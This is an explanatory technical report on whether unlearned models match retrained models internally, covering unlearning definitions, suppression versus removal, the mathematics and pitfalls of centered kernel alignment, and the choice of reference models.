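# Do Unlearned Models Resemble Models That Never Saw the Data? Comparing Their Internal Representations

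## What is an unlearned model compared with, and why look inside it?

Machine unlearning is the task of changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen some of its training data. Cao and Yang introduced the term in 2015. The first motive was legal. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their data deleted, but deleting someone's photographs from a server does not change a model that has already trained on them. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers have since used the same term for removing copyrighted books, the effects of mislabelled examples, and knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

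The obvious solution is to retrain from scratch without the data, which works but is slow. In *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric For Strong Unlearning* (Jeon, Jeung and colleagues, 2024), retraining an ImageNet image classifier without five classes took about 44 hours, while twelve shortcuts took between 1.4 and 13 hours. Someone still has to check whether a shortcut worked, and most checks examine only the model's outputs. A smaller group of studies compares the numbers the model computes on the way to its output with those of a model that never trained on the data.

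### The models and the formal goal

The training data splits into the forget set, whose influence someone wants to remove, and the retain set, which is everything else. The original model is trained on both. An unlearning method changes the original model's weights (the numbers adjusted during training) to produce the unlearned model. Running the original training procedure on the retain set alone gives the retrained model.

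Training involves chance. A random seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data end in somewhat different models. There is therefore no single set of weights for an unlearning method to hit, and the formal goal concerns distributions. Let T be the weights of a retrained model and U the weights of an unlearned one, both random because of the seeds. In the definition that Triantafillou and colleagues take from Neel and colleagues (2021), a method achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set R of possible weights,

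$$\Pr[U \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[T \in R] + \delta \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr[T \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[U \in R] + \delta.$$

Suppose ε is 0.1 and δ is 0. If 20% of retrained models fall in some region R, then between 18.1% and 22.1% of unlearned models must fall there too, and the same rule applies to every other region. When ε and δ are both zero, the two distributions are identical. This is exact unlearning, which *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) describes as sampling from the models that training on the retain set produces. According to *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024), the report on the first unlearning competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, the only known way to do this for deep networks is to retrain all or part of the network. All other methods are approximate.

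*Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023) reports two objections to using the retrained model as the yardstick. Thudi and colleagues showed that training on two datasets with no examples in common can produce arbitrarily close weights, so matching a retrained model's weights doesn't prove that the forget set played no part in training. Goel and colleagues argued that retraining with different settings gives a different distribution, so a method can score badly for not matching one particular retrained model. The second objection is more troublesome for comparing models' internal representations, because somebody has to choose the training recipe for the reference model, which stands in for a model that never saw the data.

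### Activations

A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which takes the numbers from the layer below and computes new ones. The vector that a layer computes for a given input is called the layer's activations, or the model's representation of that input.

When ResNet-50, a common image classifier, processes a photograph, an average-pooling layer near the end of the network outputs 2,048 numbers. A final linear layer turns these into 1,000 scores, one for each ImageNet class, and the model predicts the class with the highest score. Jeon and colleagues call the last one to three linear layers the head and everything before them the encoder. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (Kim, Cha and Kim, 2025) compares its image classifiers at the encoder's output, which in a ResNet is the vector after average pooling.

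A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector for each token at every layer. Given the text "The novelist was born in", the model predicts the next token from the vector at "in", so a birthplace learned in training should show up there. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, examine such positions in Llama models, each immediately before a token of the answer.

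The formal goal is about weights, but it also constrains activations. A model's activations depend only on its weights and its input, so any set of activation patterns corresponds to some set R of weights, and the two inequalities apply to R. If a method meets the definition, its models will therefore have activations distributed like those of retrained models. The converse doesn't hold, because models whose activations agree at one layer can still have different weights above it. Checking the inequalities directly would require a great many models of each kind. Comparing the activations of an unlearned and a retrained model on the same test inputs takes much less computation, and a clear mismatch, larger than the difference between two retrained models, is evidence against the method.

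### What unlearning methods do to a model

The methods below come up often. The first four come from work on image classifiers, though language-model researchers also use gradient ascent and random labels. The last three are for language models.

- Gradient ascent runs training backwards on the forget set. Ordinary training lowers the loss, a measure of the model's error, and gradient ascent changes the weights so as to raise it. Lee and colleagues note that without any restraint this makes language models collapse altogether.
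- Random labels: the method goes on training the model on the forget set, with a wrong label drawn at random for each example.
- SalUn, from Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, also trains on random labels but changes only the weights to which the loss on the forget set is most sensitive, by default about half of them. A term for the retain set protects the rest of the model's ability.
- NegGrad+, from Kurmanji and colleagues, trains on both sets at once, lowering the loss on the retain set and raising it on the forget set.
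- Negative preference optimization (NPO) borrows from preference training, in which a model learns to favour some answers over others. It treats the forget-set answers as the ones to avoid.
- "I don't know" training teaches the model to give that reply, or something like it, to questions about the forget set.
- Representation misdirection (RMU) works on the activations themselves and steers them towards random targets when the input concerns the forget set.

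RMU is the only one of these methods whose objective is defined on activations. The other six objectives depend only on the outputs, so any weight change that produces the target outputs satisfies them, even one confined to the last layer.

### How output tests can pass while the inside stays the same

The most common output test is accuracy on the forget set. The other standard test is a membership inference attack, which tries to determine from a model's outputs whether an example was in its training set. In the basic version that Kurmanji and colleagues describe, the attacker trains a small classifier on the model's losses to tell forgotten examples from examples the model never saw. A score of 50% is no better than guessing, which is the desired result. When the forget set was one class of the image dataset CIFAR-10, this attack scored 71% against the original ResNet-18 and 49% against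 the model retrained without that class.

A toy classifier sorts pictures into three classes: cat, dog and ship. Its encoder turns each picture into three numbers, which its last layer uses unchanged as the class scores. For a picture of a ship, the encoder outputs (0.5, 0.2, 5), so the classifier answers "ship". To make the model forget ships, an engineer edits the last layer so that the ship score is always −100. The same picture now scores 0.5, 0.2 and −100, and the classifier answers "cat".

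Forget-set accuracy drops from 100% to 0%, the same as a model trained only on cats and dogs would get. Accuracy on cats and dogs doesn't change. The membership attack has almost no signal to use, because the model gives the label "ship" a probability of practically zero for both the ships it trained on and new ones. But the encoder hasn't changed at all. It still gives ships a large third number, and anyone who has the weights can put a working last layer back on. This is usually called suppression, meaning that the knowledge no longer shows in the outputs but is still encoded inside the model.

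Jeon and colleagues did almost exactly this to a real network. They froze the encoder of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and trained only its single-layer head to copy the original model's outputs, with the score of the forgotten class set to minus infinity. This took 6.2 seconds. Compared with five published methods, it ranked first on membership inference and second on a measure of how closely the output probabilities match the retrained model's.

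They then tested the published methods by giving each unlearned model a new head and training only that head on 2% of the training data. The new heads recognised the forgotten class with over 82% accuracy on encoders unlearned with random labels, SalUn or a third method, Bad-T, but with at most 41% on the retrained model's encoder. These results cover one class and one small network, but the gap is too wide to be explained by the new head, which got the same small amount of training in every case.

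For language models, the evidence comes from relearning tests instead. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) applied a restrained form of gradient ascent to Yi-6B, a model with six billion weights. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the learning rate, and one round of fine-tuning on the forget set brought it back to about 77%. By itself, this recovery is weaker evidence than the experiment with new heads, because fine-tuning on the forget set would also teach the material to a retrained model. Relearning tests need to check whether the knowledge returns faster than a model without it could learn it.

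### Three pairs of models

A study of activations needs to compare all three pairs of models. Most of this work scores each pair with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when inputs that have similar activations in one model largely have similar activations in the other.

Comparing the original model with the retrained one shows how much the forget set affected the model's internal representations. An unlearning method has to remove this difference. If the two models already have a similarity score of 0.99, perhaps because the forget set was tiny, the test can hardly distinguish successful unlearning from doing nothing.

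The score between the unlearned model and the original shows how much the method changed the activations at a given layer. A score close to 1 suggests that the edit is above that layer, as in the toy classifier, where the score would be exactly 1. A low score means that the activations moved, but it doesn't show where they moved to.

The score between the unlearned model and the retrained one bears on the goal itself, but it means little in isolation. Some invented scores show why:

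| Original with retrained | Unlearned with original | Unlearned with retrained | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.80 | The method left this layer alone |
| 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.30 | The method damaged the layer |
| 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.95 | The layer moved towards the retrained model |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | The test can't tell |

In the top row, the original model would score 0.80 against the retrained model without any unlearning, so the same score for an unlearned model could mislead if a paper reported nothing else. Kim and colleagues guard against this by plotting each method's similarity to the original model against its similarity to the retrained one. Two models retrained with different seeds don't match perfectly, so the most one can ask of an unlearned model is the score between those two, rather than 1.

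### Matching a retrained model and lacking the knowledge

A retrained model often doesn't look as if it has forgotten the removed data. Fan and colleagues removed a random 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images and retrained a ResNet-18 on the rest. The retrained model misclassified only 5.24% of the removed images, about the same as its 5.74% error on the ordinary test set. It had never seen those images, but it had trained on thousands of others from the same classes. An unlearned model that misclassified all of them would be far from the formal goal of matching the retrained model.

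Triantafillou and colleagues think the word "unlearning" covers two different tasks. They propose "untraining" for removing the influence of the examples in the forget set, so that the result matches a model trained without them. They reserve "unlearning" for removing the whole concept or behaviour those examples represent, so that the result matches a model trained on no instance of it. In their illustration, the forget set contains two circles and a star, and the rest of the dataset has many circles but few stars. A model trained without the forget set still gets the circles right but fails on the star. *Position* (2026), a paper on loose use of the term for language models, is stricter. It accepts that changing a model's behaviour may serve many purposes, but counts only closeness to a model retrained without the forget set as unlearning.

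Which of the two someone wants depends on the reason for forgetting. When a user asks for deletion, Kurmanji and colleagues want the error on the forgotten examples to be only as high as the retrained model's, because unusually high error can reveal that an example was in the training data. When the goal is to remove a harmful bias, they want the error as high as possible. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that membership inference is the wrong test for removing dangerous knowledge, because a model can show no trace of the particular documents in the forget set and still have learned the subject from others.

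A model can also lack knowledge of the forget set without matching a retrained model. Gradient ascent with no restraint, for example, can leave a language model that produces nothing sensible about the forget set or anything else.

High similarity between an unlearned model and a retrained one is evidence that the knowledge is gone only to the extent that the retrained model lacks it. This is most plausible when the forget set contains every training example of what is to be forgotten. Even then, some ability can remain. The retrained encoder of Jeon and colleagues had seen no images of the forgotten class, yet a new head on it still reached up to 41% accuracy, compared with 10% for random guessing among ten classes. Features learned from the other nine classes evidently help identify the tenth.

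For a large language model, there may be no retrained model to match, even in principle. Researchers usually start with a pretrained model whose training data they neither control nor know in detail, and Triantafillou and colleagues note that the forget set may not have been in that data at all. In that case, researchers can only ask whether the model still has the knowledge.

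## How does centered kernel alignment compare two models, and what can it miss?

Two networks that do the same job rarely use the same unit for the same purpose. In two copies of a ResNet trained from different seeds, unit 7 of the first may respond to fur, while its closest match in the second is unit 1,900 or a mixture of forty units. A unit-by-unit comparison would therefore show almost no similarity. CKA avoids this problem by measuring how similar the test inputs are to each other within each model, then comparing those similarities between the two models.

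Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) brought centered kernel alignment into the study of neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. The formula comes from earlier work on kernels, which are functions that measure how similar two inputs are. Its linear version is the same as the RV coefficient, which statisticians have had since 1976. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, and Le, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *POUR*, apply the linear version to unlearned image classifiers.

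### From activations to a score

Both models receive the same *n* test inputs, and the researcher records their activations at one layer. The first model's activations form a matrix X with one row per input and one column per unit, and the second model's form a matrix Y in the same way. The matrices may have different numbers of columns, but corresponding rows must belong to the same input.

The first step is to center each matrix by subtracting each column's average from that column, so that every unit has a mean of zero over the test inputs. From here on, X and Y stand for the centered matrices.

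The second step is to compute a Gram matrix for each model, XXᵀ and YYᵀ. Both are *n* × *n*, however many units the layers have. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the dot product of the activations for inputs *i* and *j*. It is large when the two inputs lie in the same direction from the average, and negative when they lie in opposite directions.

The third step multiplies matching entries of the two Gram matrices and adds up the products. The total is large if the same pairs of inputs are similar in both models. It also equals the sum of the squared entries of YᵀX, which contains the dot product of every unit in one model with every unit in the other. This sum is the squared Frobenius norm of YᵀX, written ‖YᵀX‖_F².

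Finally, dividing by the sizes of the two Gram matrices gives linear CKA:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}.$$

Centered kernel alignment is the cosine of the angle between the two Gram matrices, each treated as a long list of numbers. It is 1 when one Gram matrix is a multiple of the other, and 0 when no unit in X has any linear correlation with any unit in Y.

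The numerator, divided by (n − 1)², is the linear case of the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which Gretton and colleagues proposed in 2005 as a test of whether two sets of variables are independent. For two uncentered Gram matrices K and L,

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)=\frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KHLH),\qquad H=I-\tfrac1n\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top,$$

where the matrix H does the centering and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. CKA is then HSIC(K, L) divided by the square root of HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L). Other kernels can replace the dot product. The usual alternative is the RBF kernel, which falls off with the distance between two inputs and, when its width is small, makes the score depend mostly on which inputs are close neighbours. Kornblith and colleagues got similar results with both kernels in most of their experiments.

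### Changes that leave the score alone

Rotating a model's activations doesn't change its Gram matrix, so it doesn't change CKA. The same is true of shuffling the order of the units, which is a special case of rotation. Multiplying all activations by the same positive number has no effect on CKA because the denominator cancels it, and centering removes any constant that a model adds to its activations for every input. Le and colleagues adopted CKA because they wanted a measure that would not change when two retrained models differ only by a rotation or a uniform change of scale.

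CKA is deliberately designed so that stretching a model's activations along a single direction changes the score. But if one unit's activations double, the next layer can halve its weights on that unit and produce the same output. One could therefore argue for a score that ignores every invertible linear change, as older methods based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA) do. CCA finds the combinations of units in each model that correlate best with each other.

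Kornblith and colleagues give two reasons why a similarity score should not be invariant to every invertible linear transformation of a layer's activations. First, they prove that such a score gives the same result for any two models once the layer has at least as many units as there are test inputs and the activations have full rank. It would be useless with 1,000 photographs and ResNet-50's 2,048 numbers per photograph. Second, they argue that scale matters because gradient descent learns first along the directions with the most variance, and networks trained from different seeds tend to share their largest directions.

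Their main evidence is a matching test. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 from different random starts, then looked for each layer's most similar layer in another copy, which should be the one at the same depth. Linear CKA picked the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and between 1.4% and 15.1% for the CCA methods. The advantage was much smaller for Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, where every method did reasonably well and one of the CCA scores was among the best. The test shows only that CKA can tell layers apart, which requires much less sensitivity than detecting whether one class or one fact is missing.

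### A worked example

Suppose a layer has two units. One records the topic of a question and the other records a fact about the person in it. The four test inputs are:

| Input | Topic unit | Fact unit |
|---|---|---|
| Novelist, born in Spain | 10 | 1 |
| Novelist, born elsewhere | 10 | −1 |
| Footballer, born in Spain | −10 | 1 |
| Footballer, born elsewhere | −10 | −1 |

Both columns already average zero. The matrix XᵀX has 400 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its Frobenius norm is √(400² + 4²) = 400.02.

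Now an unlearning method deletes the fact unit and leaves the topic unit alone. Nobody can recover a birthplace from what remains. The new matrix Y has one column, YᵀY is 400, and YᵀX is (400, 0). The score is

$$\frac{400^2}{400.02\times 400}\approx 0.99995.$$

The Gram matrices show why. In the original model, the dot products of the first input with all four inputs are 101, 99, −99 and −101. After the deletion, they are 100, 100, −100 and −100. Deleting the fact changed each dot product by only about 1%.

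In a second edit, the method keeps both units but makes the topic ten times smaller and the fact ten times larger. The first input becomes (1, 10), the second (1, −10), and so on. All of the information is still there. A following layer could multiply one unit by ten and divide the other by ten, and it would have the original activations back. But YᵀY now has 4 and 400 on its diagonal, and YᵀX has 40 and 40, so the score is

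$$\frac{40^2+40^2}{400.02\times 400.02}\approx 0.02.$$

CKA with the original model can be almost 1 for a model that has lost the fact completely and almost 0 for a model that has lost nothing. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) generalizes the second case with a series of pairs whose CKA is 2M/(M² + 1), which tends to zero as M grows. Setting M to 100 gives the 0.02 above.

### Why the largest directions decide the score

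Principal components are the directions along which a set of activations varies most, in descending order. Let λᵢ be the variance of the first model's *i*-th component (up to a constant factor), μⱼ the same for the second model's *j*-th component, and rᵢⱼ the correlation between the two components over the test inputs. Kornblith and colleagues show that linear CKA can be rewritten as

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,r_{ij}^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}.$$

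Centered kernel alignment weights each squared correlation by the product of the two variances. In the original model, the topic has 100 times the variance of the fact, so when two models share both directions, agreement about the topic counts 10,000 times as much as agreement about the fact.

If a method erases component *k* and changes nothing else, the score falls to the square root of 1 − λₖ²/Σλᵢ². With two components, erasing one with half the variance of the other gives a score of 0.89, and erasing one with a tenth of the variance gives 0.995.

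Kornblith and colleagues found that two networks trained on CIFAR-10 shared a space of about ten dimensions in the layer before the output, roughly one per class. A whole class therefore takes up one of the few large directions. In the idealised geometry that Le and colleagues build on, ten classes sit at equal distances from each other and span nine directions of equal variance. If the test inputs cover all ten classes equally, projecting out one class's direction lowers CKA with the original model only from 1 to √(8/9), or about 0.94. Knowledge of one person's birthplace presumably takes up far less of the variance in a language model, which is one reason to doubt that CKA can detect its removal at all.

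CKA also responds weakly to small changes. *AttnDiff* (2026), which uses CKA to trace whether one language model derives from another, proves that 1 − CKA is at most 2ε², where ε is the relative change in the centered Gram matrix. Halving the change therefore cuts the maximum possible drop to a quarter. A score of 0.99 looks like near-perfect agreement, but it means that the Gram matrix has changed by at least 7%. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) derives similar quadratic behaviour and treats it as an advantage because it makes the score robust to small disturbances. The same robustness can hide the trace of a few deleted documents.

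### Lost features and new features get the same score

CKA is symmetric, so swapping X and Y doesn't change it. Its value therefore doesn't distinguish an unlearned model that lacks some of the retrained model's features from one that has extra features, such as leftovers from the forget set.

Suppose the retrained model has two uncorrelated features of equal variance, A and B. One unlearned model has only A, so the sum in the numerator is 1, the denominator is √2 × √1, and the score is 0.71. Another unlearned model has A and B plus two more uncorrelated features of the same variance, C and D, which it kept from the original model. The numerator is 2, the denominator is √2 × √4, and the score is again 0.71.

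The first model has lost half of what it should know, and the second has forgotten too little. The score doesn't distinguish them, even though they need opposite repairs. Also comparing them with the original model helps only if C and D make up enough of the variance to affect the result. *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?* (Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich, 2026) therefore measures missing and extraneous features separately.

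### Too few inputs push the score up

The score is estimated from a sample of test inputs, though the examples so far have treated it as exact. With few inputs and many units, the ordinary formula overestimates it.

Centered kernel alignment can give two unrelated models a high score when there are few inputs, because of the diagonal of the Gram matrix, which holds the dot product of each input's representation with itself. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random vectors are almost at right angles, so the entries off the diagonal are small compared with those on it. Any two such Gram matrices look alike, even if the models have nothing to do with each other. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) quotes an approximation for the score of unrelated random matrices. When both have *p*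 units and *n* inputs, it simplifies to p/(p + n + 1). With 2,048 units, two unrelated models would score 0.95 on 100 inputs, 0.67 on 1,000 and 0.17 on 10,000.

Real activations vary mainly along a few directions, so the inflation should be smaller than this. It is still a problem for unlearning, because a forget set may contain only a few hundred examples. If all three pairs of models score above 0.95 on them, the differences between the pairs are very hard to see.

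Murphy and colleagues show that the ordinary CKA score can be badly misleading. They compared two image classifiers with recordings of human brain activity for the same pictures, then shuffled the recordings so that they no longer matched the pictures. For one kind of recording, the score was the same before and after shuffling. They recommend that any such study include random data and shuffled data as controls.

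The standard correction is an estimator of HSIC by Song and colleagues. It sets the diagonals of K and L to zero, giving K̃ and L̃, and adjusts the centering so that no input ever pairs with itself:

$$\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K\tilde L)+\frac{(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde L\mathbf 1)}{(n-1)(n-2)}-\frac{2}{n-2}\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\tilde L\mathbf 1\right].$$

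Using this for all three HSIC terms gives debiased CKA, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is close to zero for unrelated data. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) uses the same zeroed diagonals in a version that works on small batches, because large networks make it difficult to hold a whole dataset's activations in memory. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) applied the correction to 25,000 inputs and got at most 0.00054 on the shuffled control.

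Debiasing corrects for the sample of inputs but not for the weighting by variance. In the worked example, the debiased score after deleting the fact is still 0.99996.

The number of inputs affects CKA even with a good estimator. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), most versions of CKA stabilized at about 10,000 ImageNet images, but a version with a narrow RBF kernel needed 30,000. *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (2024) compared ten pairs of synthetic datasets and got different results on the same data depending on the combination of kernel, HSIC estimator and scoring method. CKA scores of 0.85 in one study and 0.90 in another may therefore differ only because the studies used different formulas.

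### Changing the score without changing the model

The best-known criticism of CKA is *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (2022), by Davari, Horoi and colleagues. In one experiment, described in the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), they took two identical sets of activations and moved the activations for a single input in one set. CKA fell almost to zero, although the classes were as easy to separate as before.

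One input can do this because moving it far enough creates a new direction with more variance than all the others together, and that direction then dominates the weighted sum. In the four-input example, pushing the first input ever further along a new third unit lowers CKA to a limit of 0.34. With 1,000 inputs and a single dominant direction that splits them evenly, as the topic does, the limit would be about 0.001. A linear classifier could ignore the extra unit. Davari and colleagues also altered several layers of a network to produce CKA values they had chosen in advance, while the network's behaviour hardly changed. They conclude that the score is easy to manipulate and call for caution in using it.

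Ordinary optimization can lower CKA without much change in what a model does. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports an experiment that trained language models to have low CKA with one another. Their CKA fell, but their outputs remained very similar, and so did the gradients of their prediction loss. An unlearning method whose objective includes a term for activations could lower CKA in the same way by accident, so this weakness may matter even without a deliberate attack on CKA.

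*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that adding strong random noise to one of two identical sets of activations also lowers CKA, to the order of √(k/P), where *k* is the number of dimensions the activations occupy and *P* is the number of inputs. For ten dimensions and 10,000 inputs, that is about 0.03. A low score between an unlearned and a retrained model can therefore mean that the unlearned model still has all the original information, with added noise.

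CKA can also stay high when a model's performance drops sharply. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) points out that rotating a layer's activations leaves CKA at exactly 1 but usually makes the layers above perform much worse, because they were trained on the unrotated version. The same paper joined parts of different networks and found good performance at connections where CKA had dropped considerably. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (2026) replaced one layer of a network at a time, with either its initial weights or fresh random ones, and tested which measures best predicted the resulting accuracy. Linear CKA distinguished the two kinds of replacement but predicted accuracy less well than two other measures, one of which simply counted disagreements between activations.

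Recent replies to these criticisms mostly concern estimation. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, found that the usual debiased score is too low when a study records only some of a layer's units. By their formula, two perfectly matched sets of activations with 300 dimensions would score about 0.40 if the study sampled 200 units from each. Their new estimator corrects most of this bias, which is a serious problem for brain recordings but a small one for unlearning, where researchers can usually read every unit. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that no estimator of CKA can be unbiased. They study the distance between the two Gram matrices without CKA's normalization, and the square of that distance does have an unbiased estimator. But the distance grows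 if one model's activations double in size, and it still gives most weight to the directions with the largest variance.

*Contravariance Theory* corrects the weighting by removing differences of scale and redundant copies of features before computing the score. It proves that the corrected CKA is 1 for models that are equivalent by its definition, even when the raw score is close to 0.

### Other ways to compare activations

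Four other measures are often used alongside CKA. Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) keeps only the principal components that explain most of the variance, commonly 99%, and runs canonical correlation analysis on those. Cosine similarity compares the two models' activation vectors for the same input, unit by unit. Procrustes distance rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining mismatch. PCA shift measures how far the average activation moves along the original model's first principal component.

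The table applies them to the worked example, with two more edits, swapping the two units and adding 10 to the topic unit for every input. The Procrustes row shows the highest cosine that a rotation can achieve between the centered matrices, so 1 means a perfect fit, as it does for CKA.

| Measure | Fact deleted | Topic shrunk, fact enlarged | Units swapped | 10 added to topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
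| Linear CKA | 0.99995 | 0.02 | 1 | 1 |
| SVCCA (99%) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cosine, averaged over inputs | 0.995 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Procrustes, as a similarity | 0.995 | 0.20 | 1 | 1 |
| PCA shift | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

None of the five measures changes much when the fact is deleted. SVCCA does worst because the topic explains 99.01% of the variance, so the method discards the fact before the comparison. Procrustes is about a hundred times as sensitive to the deletion as CKA because it weights directions by their standard deviations instead of their variances, but it still scores 0.995. It may also track changes in a model's behaviour better than CKA. The 2023 survey cites work by Ding and colleagues in which it generally did, while a similar analysis by Hayne and colleagues found that the two did about equally well and that both did better than the CCA methods.

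Cosine similarity and PCA shift pick up changes that CKA ignores, such as a constant vector added to every input's representation. They make sense only when each unit represents the same thing in both models. That is a reasonable assumption for an original model and the unlearned model made from it, but much less so for a model retrained from a different seed.

Yong and colleagues use a variant of cosine similarity alongside CKA. They compute the average shift in activations from the original model to the unlearned model and from the original to the retrained model, then take the cosine between the two shifts. This tests whether unlearning moved the activations in the same direction as retraining did, which a symmetric score can't do. But both shifts subtract the same original average, so if the unlearned and retrained models both had an average activation near zero for the forgotten images,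 the cosine would be close to 1 even if their activations for individual images were unrelated.

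## Which model counts as one that never saw the data?

The formal goal of unlearning is defined relative to a model that never trained on the forget set, so researchers have to build such a model before they can compare activations with it. They can retrain from random weights on the retain set, fine-tune an existing pretrained model on the retain set, or pretrain a new model on text with a whole subject filtered out. Each option repeats a different part of the training history, so a match with each shows something different. Researchers who lack the resources for any of these use substitutes such as the original model.

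### Retraining from scratch

Retraining on the retain set changes only the data and keeps the architecture and training recipe fixed. It follows the formal definition most closely and is practical for small image classifiers. Dolgova and colleagues trained ResNet-56 classifiers on CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training images in 100 classes, grouped into 20 superclasses of five, such as trees or fish. They used one class from each superclass as the forget set, then trained more ResNet-56 models with the same settings on the remaining 80% of the images.

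These retrained models also received fewer weight updates, about 31,000 compared with 39,000 for the original models, because the recipe goes through the data 200 times in batches of 256 whatever the size of the dataset. This may cause some of the difference in activations. The formal definition counts that difference as part of the target because it takes the whole training procedure as given. A researcher who wants to know what the forget set contributed would do better to keep the number of updates equal.

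A retrained model can also have features that the original lacks. Dolgova and colleagues prove this for a very small network and an arbitrarily small forget set. In their construction, the full data supports an easy shortcut, and the forget set cancels out the evidence for a second, more complicated pattern. A model retrained without the forget set learns the second pattern and relies on it much more than on the shortcut. An unlearning method that only removes features can't produce such a model.

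### Fine-tuning on the retain set only

Retraining a large language model from scratch costs too much for most researchers, so they usually repeat only the last stage of training. The standard example is TOFU, a benchmark of GPT-4-written questions and answers about invented authors. Because the authors don't exist, a model can only have learned about them from the fine-tuning. Researchers fine-tune one copy of a pretrained model on all the authors to get the original model, and another copy on only the authors to be kept to get the retain-only fine-tuned model. In the most common split, the forget set is 10% of the data.

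The two copies start from identical weights, so a given unit probably has much the same function in both. This makes cosine similarity a reasonable measure here. The design also gives exact control over which data about the invented authors each model is trained on.

But TOFU tests the removal of facts learned in a short final stage of training, and facts that appeared many times in pretraining may be harder to remove. Fine-tuning on a small set may also change the activations so little that the original and reference models have a CKA close to 1 before any unlearning.

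Lee and colleagues used activation patching to measure how much difference the missing data makes. They copied one model's activations at a layer into the original model and recorded how far the probability of the right answer fell. Their score is 0 if the copied activations carry all of the forget-set knowledge and 1 if they lack as much of it as the reference model's activations do. They scored Llama models fine-tuned on 99%, 95% and 90% of TOFU, whose training data left out 10%, 50% and all of the forget set, respectively.

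With one billion weights, the three models scored 0.153, 0.496 and 1, the last by definition because it is the reference. The score is therefore roughly proportional to the share of the forget set that a model has missed. This means the test is easier to pass if the reference model has accidentally seen part of the forget set, perhaps because copies remained in the retain set. With eight billion weights, the first two scores fell slightly, to 0.101 and 0.455. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the greater capacity of larger models, whose activations change less when a little data is missing. If they are right, the difference that these comparisons depend on shrinks as models grow.

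Some image studies also fine-tune a pretrained model on only the retained data and call it retrained. For their CIFAR-100 experiments with ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, Dolgova and colleagues started from weights pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a collection of photographs in some 21,000 categories. Those categories almost certainly include many of the animals and plants in CIFAR-100. The reference model was not trained on the CIFAR-100 pictures of the forgotten classes, but it had probably been trained on other pictures of the same things.

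### Pretraining on filtered text

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text from which they had removed dual-use biology. Dual-use biology is knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon but could also serve medicine.

Their filter uses a list of terms that a language model drew up from 24,453 documents on the subject, and it flags any training document containing at least two of them. The stronger version removes every flagged document, which amounted to 8.42% of the main corpus and 9.36% of a smaller corpus used in the last stage of training. The weaker version filters the main corpus the same way but passes the flagged documents from the last stage to a classifier, which kept nearly half of them. The filtered models went through their remaining text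 slightly more than once so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens. Training length was therefore equal, unlike in the CIFAR-100 experiment, where it differed between the original and retrained classifiers.

A filtered model is the right reference when the goal is to remove a subject, the task for which Triantafillou and colleagues reserve the word "unlearning". It is less suitable when the goal is to delete particular documents, because the filter removes many others too. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much rather than too little, and the 8% of a general corpus that they filtered out must include a lot of harmless biology. An unlearned model that retains ordinary biology knowledge should therefore differ from the filtered one, which would partly explain a lower CKA between them. The filter also lets through any document on the subject that contains fewer than two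 of the listed terms.

There is good evidence that the filtered models lack the knowledge. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on text about the subject, 300 million tokens in all. Models that had learned the subject and received safeguards after training resisted for less than a tenth as long. However, the filtering kept out only a modest amount of knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model only until it scored 50% on WMDP-Bio, a four-way multiple-choice test of the subject on which guessing scores 25%.

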